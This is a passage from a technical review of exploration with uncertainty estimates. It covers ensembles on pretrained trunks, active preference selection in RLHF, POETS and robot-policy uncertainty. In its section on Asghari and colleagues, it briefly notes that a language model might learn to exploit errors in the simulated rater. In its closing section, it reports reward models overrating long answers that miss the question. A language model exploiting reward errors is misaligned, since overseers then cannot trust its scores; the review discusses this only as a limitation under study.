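Tuning can also reverse a ranking. Riquelme and colleagues tested settings tuned on Statlog, where one action is best about 80% of the time. These settings cut the regret of the linear model with an exact posterior from 7.3 to 2.5 on stock-price data, but raised it from 10 to 81 on the wheel with a 10% ring. The settings probably made the learner explore less, which helps only if good options are easy to find. In most real searches, nobody can tune on the problem in advance. Li and colleagues greatly improved HMC on pest control by trying 200 network designs, but each design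 took three complete searches to assess.

Most of the optimisation tests have little or no noise, so they hardly penalise a method that fails to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. The decoupled prior-fitted networks, which do separate them, had only a small advantage on nearly noiseless functions. A method's success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that it would explore well in a laboratory where repeated measurements vary.

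The length of the run determines whether exploration has time to reduce total regret. The stock-price data cover only 3,713 days, and each option is a portfolio whose return is a linear function of the price changes the learner sees. A linear model is therefore correct, and its posterior is exact. Even so, choosing greedily with this model gave a regret of 2.2, compared with 7.3 for Thompson sampling, whose choices do not depend on how many rounds remain.

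## Do these methods still work on large pretrained models?

The networks in these benchmarks were small enough to train many times, but that is impractical for a language model with nine billion weights. At two bytes per weight, 100 copies would take 1.8 terabytes before any training. The full gradient matrix would take about 320 exabytes in single precision. Perturbed refitting would require retraining the whole model before each choice.

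Researchers therefore use one shared pretrained network, the trunk, and add a small component to represent uncertainty. This component can be a set of output networks called heads, a set of branches that each slightly modify a layer, or a calculation on the trunk's features after training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten linear heads on a frozen Gemma model with two billion weights. The heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the whole ensemble takes up about 9.34 gigabytes, the same as a model with one head.

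### Learning from choices between two answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns a score r for each answer from these choices, usually by assuming that

P(y chosen over y′) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is the surrogate, and the learner explores by choosing which pairs of answers to show people.

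Disagreement among raters is aleatoric, because more data will not make people with different tastes agree. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar kind of answer is epistemic, because a few of the raters' choices would show how people judge it. The next table gives an example of each, with an ensemble of heads predicting the choice. The aleatoric and epistemic variances add up to 0.25 in both rows, so the total does not distinguish the two pairs of answers.

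| Pair of answers | Predictions of the heads | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, but raters split evenly | All 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar | Half 10%, half 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that selecting the comparisons with predictions nearest 50% was no better than selecting at random. They suspect that rater disagreement varied so much between comparisons that it obscured the epistemic uncertainty.

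The heads can also give different scores but predict the same choice, as when one head scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10. A learner can avoid this problem by measuring the variance of the predicted choice probability, or by adding a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

### The first results with language models

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, put ten small heads on a frozen Gemini Nano model. A penalty kept each head near its own random initial weights. For every prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 answers and the learner selected two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choice between them. Two labels from this simulator for the same query matched only 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected if raters split 75–25.

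The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one head and takes the answer that head scores highest, then draws other heads until one scores a different answer highest. With about 3,000 queries, it matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high predicted scores. Choosing the pair with the largest variance in predicted choice probability worked well at first but later fell behind, possibly because it also gathered information about poor answers.

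### Exploration with a nine-billion-parameter model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended this work by training the language model during exploration. They started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, their information-directed learner does the following:

1. The current language model generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs.
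2. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts the choice for every pair.
3. The learner requests a choice for the pair whose predicted probability varies most between members.
4. After each batch, the choices update the reward model, which then supplies the signal for updating the language model.

Each ensemble member is the sum of a trained head and a fixed random head, as in random prior functions. The trained heads have two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the fixed heads have two of 256. A separate head that does not estimate uncertainty supplies the scores for training the language model. Together, these additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

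In one example, the prompt is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them is informative.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the learner matched the performance that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Offline RLHF collects all its choices on answers from the original model, then trains the reward model, then the language model. Performance was the average probability, over 1,000 prompts held out from training, that the simulated rater would choose the new model's answer over the original model's.

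The ensemble only approximates a posterior. The published description mentions neither target noise nor resampling, so the members seem to differ only in their initial weights and random priors. In the linear example, a random prior alone gave a tenth of the correct variance after nine noisy observations. Training the separate head also changes the trunk, so the random heads compute a different function of the answer even though their own weights stay fixed.

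### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

The tenfold gain combines several changes. One is to the signal that trains the language model. For an answer that the reward model expects raters to choose with probability p, the update raises or lowers the answer's log-probability in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7 for the better answer, the signals without ε are 0.2 for that answer and −0.2 for the other. An ε of 0.05, for example, would make them 0.25 and −0.15. The paper's comparisons show the effect of this and the other changes.

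| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline and periodic RLHF | Answers come from a model retrained after every 25,600 choices | Periodic did much better |
| Online RLHF without and with ε | Only the constant | Performance collapsed without it |
| Online updating without and with a reward model | Whether a reward model supplies the training signal | Only some improvement over offline without it |
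| Online RLHF and information-directed exploration | A random pair of the 16 answers, or the pair with the largest variance | Information-directed exploration did best |

The last row is the best test of the uncertainty estimate, because both learners update online and use ε. Even without an uncertainty estimate, online RLHF did much better than offline RLHF, so the estimate cannot account for the whole tenfold gain. Asghari and colleagues plot results for all four methods but give a tenfold figure only for the complete method against offline RLHF, so it is unclear exactly how much each component contributed.

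They also did not test a learner that selects pairs from predicted scores alone. The 2024 experiment included this control, and uncertainty estimates still helped a lot. But it used a frozen trunk and a different rule for selecting pairs, so the size of that benefit may not carry over.

A reward model, not people, made the choices in the experiment. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It is much larger than Gemma, which makes the task harder, but its choices follow exactly the formula that the learner assumes. The same simulator judged the final answers, so the test would not show whether the language model had learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

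Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with one million choices matching a billion offline ones. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)⁻ᵇ

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be only about 230. The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to 5,000 times as many choices as in the experiment. The tenfold gain is a measurement, while the 1,000-fold gain is a guess about two curves.

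Other studies report smaller gains or none. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) obtained results comparable to or better than those of fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Two of their selection rules use uncertainty estimates to find pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) questions whether active selection consistently beats random choice when the model is already strong. Its selection rule uses the language model's output uncertainty and the gap between predicted rewards. Neither measures disagreement among plausible reward functions, so the study is weak evidence against epistemic exploration, but it shows that random choice is a strong baseline.

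### Policy branches as Thompson samples

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, do without a separate reward model. Their method relies on a property of language models trained to earn rewards while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If π(a) is the trained model's probability of answer a and β is the strength of the penalty, then the reward for which the trained model is optimal is

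r(a) = β[log π(a) − log π_ref(a)] + constant

where π_ref is the reference model. Doubling an answer's probability therefore means raising its implied reward by 0.69β relative to an answer whose probability has not changed. An ensemble of language models is then also an ensemble of reward functions, and generating an answer from a randomly drawn member approximates Thompson sampling.

The ensemble members in POETS share a trunk and differ only in a branch at the output layer. Each branch adds the product of two thin matrices to the layer's weights, a technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). To make the branches differ, POETS gives every answer a random whole-number weight for each branch, with a mean of 1. The weight is zero about 37% of the time, and the branch then doesn't train on that answer. With 16 branches on an eight-billion-parameter model, training took 7.7% more time and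 16.8% more memory than with one branch.

Menet and colleagues tested POETS on searches for proteins, quantum circuits and drug molecules, and in training on mathematics and programming problems. They mainly compared it with GRPO, a standard training method equivalent to POETS with a single branch. GRPO tended to settle on early solutions when it reused old data, while POETS benefited from the reuse. On quantum circuits, GRPO still did worse than POETS after they adjusted how strongly it was rewarded for varied output, which suggests that POETS's advantage came from more than extra randomness.

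The next table shows the average best result over 25 runs. Higher is better within each column. POETS reused its four most recent batches.

| Method | Protein, 500 evaluations | Protein, 4,000 evaluations | Quantum circuit, 8,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| POETS | 70.4 | 92.1 | 11.5 |
| GRPO | not in the table | not in the table | 10.3 |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | 7.5 | 95.8 | 11.4 |
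| Evolution strategy without a language model | 7.6 | not compared here | 12.9 |

The language model in the evolutionary protein search had 284 billion parameters, and the protein model in POETS had 0.7 billion. POETS was far ahead of the evolutionary search after 500 evaluations but not after 4,000. On quantum circuits, the evolution strategy performed best without any language model, though it needed hand-written rules for changing a circuit.

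On the molecule tasks, the variance between branches had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.50 with the squared error. Menet and colleagues consider this well calibrated, because the correlation could reach at most 0.58 even if the predicted normal distributions were exactly right. But the correlation would be the same if every variance were 100 times too small. The test therefore supports the ranking of the uncertainties but not their size, and Thompson sampling needs both to be right.

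How much the branches disagree depends partly on tuning. One matrix in each branch starts at zero, so the branches are identical before training. Menet and colleagues choose a learning rate for the branches, between 10 and 100 times the trunk's, that makes them diverge quickly and then slowly converge. Random weights also cannot make rewards differ between branches if every answer so far has earned zero. A bootstrap without priors has the same weakness. Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound for exact Thompson sampling with a reward penalty, but not for POETS, and acknowledge that sharing a trunk may make the approximate posterior worse.

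### Post-hoc uncertainty for robot policies

A robot policy takes camera images, an instruction and the arm's position, and outputs movements. It could request another human demonstration when a task is unfamiliar. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) estimates when to request one without changing the policy or training a second one.

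They compute features for the situations in the training demonstrations and fit a Gaussian process to them. Its posterior variance depends only on where the observations are, so the method needs no outcomes. With z as the features of a new situation and Z as those of the demonstrations, the uncertainty is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

where k measures similarity, K contains the similarities between demonstrations and λ is a small constant. The value is close to 1 far from all demonstrations and close to 0 at a familiar situation.

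The test used ten simulated household tasks and a policy called SmolVLA. Each learner requested 75 demonstrations over 15 rounds, and the table gives averages over three runs. The two ensemble methods measure disagreement between two policies in different ways.

| Selection of demonstrations | Final success rate | New demonstrations out of 75 requests | Extra computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
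| Random | 54.7% | 46 | none |
| Two policies, velocity disagreement | 61.9% | 69 | 44 minutes |
| Two policies, Gaussian approximation | 64.4% | 63 | 45 minutes |
| Gaussian process on one policy's features | 65.7% | 75 | 1 minute |

The Gaussian process performed about as well as the ensembles with a small fraction of the compute. The test allowed the same demonstration to be selected more than once, and some of the Gaussian process's advantage over random selection probably came from never selecting repeats.

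The estimate mostly identified tasks with few demonstrations. Its rank correlation with failure was 0.77, compared with 0.82 for counting each task's demonstrations. Within a task, it was little better than chance at finding the starting situations in which a stronger policy would help. It did much better when Keller and colleagues changed the images or instructions, although the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change. All these results come from one policy architecture in simulation.

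Features can hide what is unfamiliar about an input. In one case, the reported position of the arm was wrong by 3 centimetres, and the estimate based on the trunk's features could not distinguish this from a normal situation. A separate estimate, computed from the position data before the trunk processed them, detected every such error.

### Can heads be ignorant of what the trunk ignores?

These methods do not work on large pretrained models if their only input is the trunk's features. Feature collapse can give a misleading answer the same features as a familiar, helpful one. Each head then gives both answers the same score, and so does each random prior function that takes those features as input.

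A less extreme version of the problem arises when different pretraining runs would have produced different features. If T stands for the trunk, the law of total variance gives

Var(r) = E[Var(r | T)] + Var(E[r | T])

The heads on one trunk estimate only the variance for that trunk, so they miss the second term. For example, if the heads on each trunk have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the trunks' average scores have a standard deviation of 1, the total variance is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, but a hundred heads on one trunk would give an estimate of about 0.01.

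Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a reward model's choices depend on the random seed used in pretraining. At each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Reward models from the same run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same answers. The difference remained in the larger models.

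Yang and Park (2026) found an even stronger effect in a smaller experiment, reported in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small networks on relations between cities, such as distances, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles within two regions. Accuracy on angles between the regions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks had nearly the same pretraining loss. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less.

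More data may not fix such a trunk. In another test, Yang and Park took networks whose pretraining data never related a city in one region to a city in the other, and fine-tuned them on the missing relations. None of 25 runs learned to generalise well between the regions. So even if a search finds the right data, the network could still fail to learn from them.

The starting trunk also matters for current reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA branches, dropout and a Bayesian linear head. No method was best in every setting. Methods with a fixed trunk did much better when it had been trained on about 26 million comparisons between answers. With a general-purpose trunk, they did worse than the methods that also adapted the trunk. The study measured the accuracy and calibration of the uncertainty estimates but did not test whether they improve exploration.

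A shared pretrained trunk can still be good enough for exploration. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its errors. But their learner chose among existing pairs of summaries and collected only 4,096 labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues let the learner choose from 100 new answers to each prompt, and their heads on one frozen trunk helped a lot. The heads only had to find useful comparisons among answers that the trunk represented differently, which doesn't require detecting every gap in what the trunk had learned.

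Training the trunk during the search, as Asghari and colleagues do, can teach it new distinctions. But the heads cannot represent uncertainty about a distinction until the trunk has learned it, so they cannot direct the search towards it before then. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network. Another option is to give a small random network direct access to the input, as the ImageNet epinet does, though that network would also respond to differences that do not matter.

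Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of separately pretrained models generalised better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. But all members still sometimes made the same mistake, such as giving high scores to long answers that did not address the question. The models had different random seeds but learned from the same text corpus and human preferences, so their agreement was not independent evidence that an answer was good.
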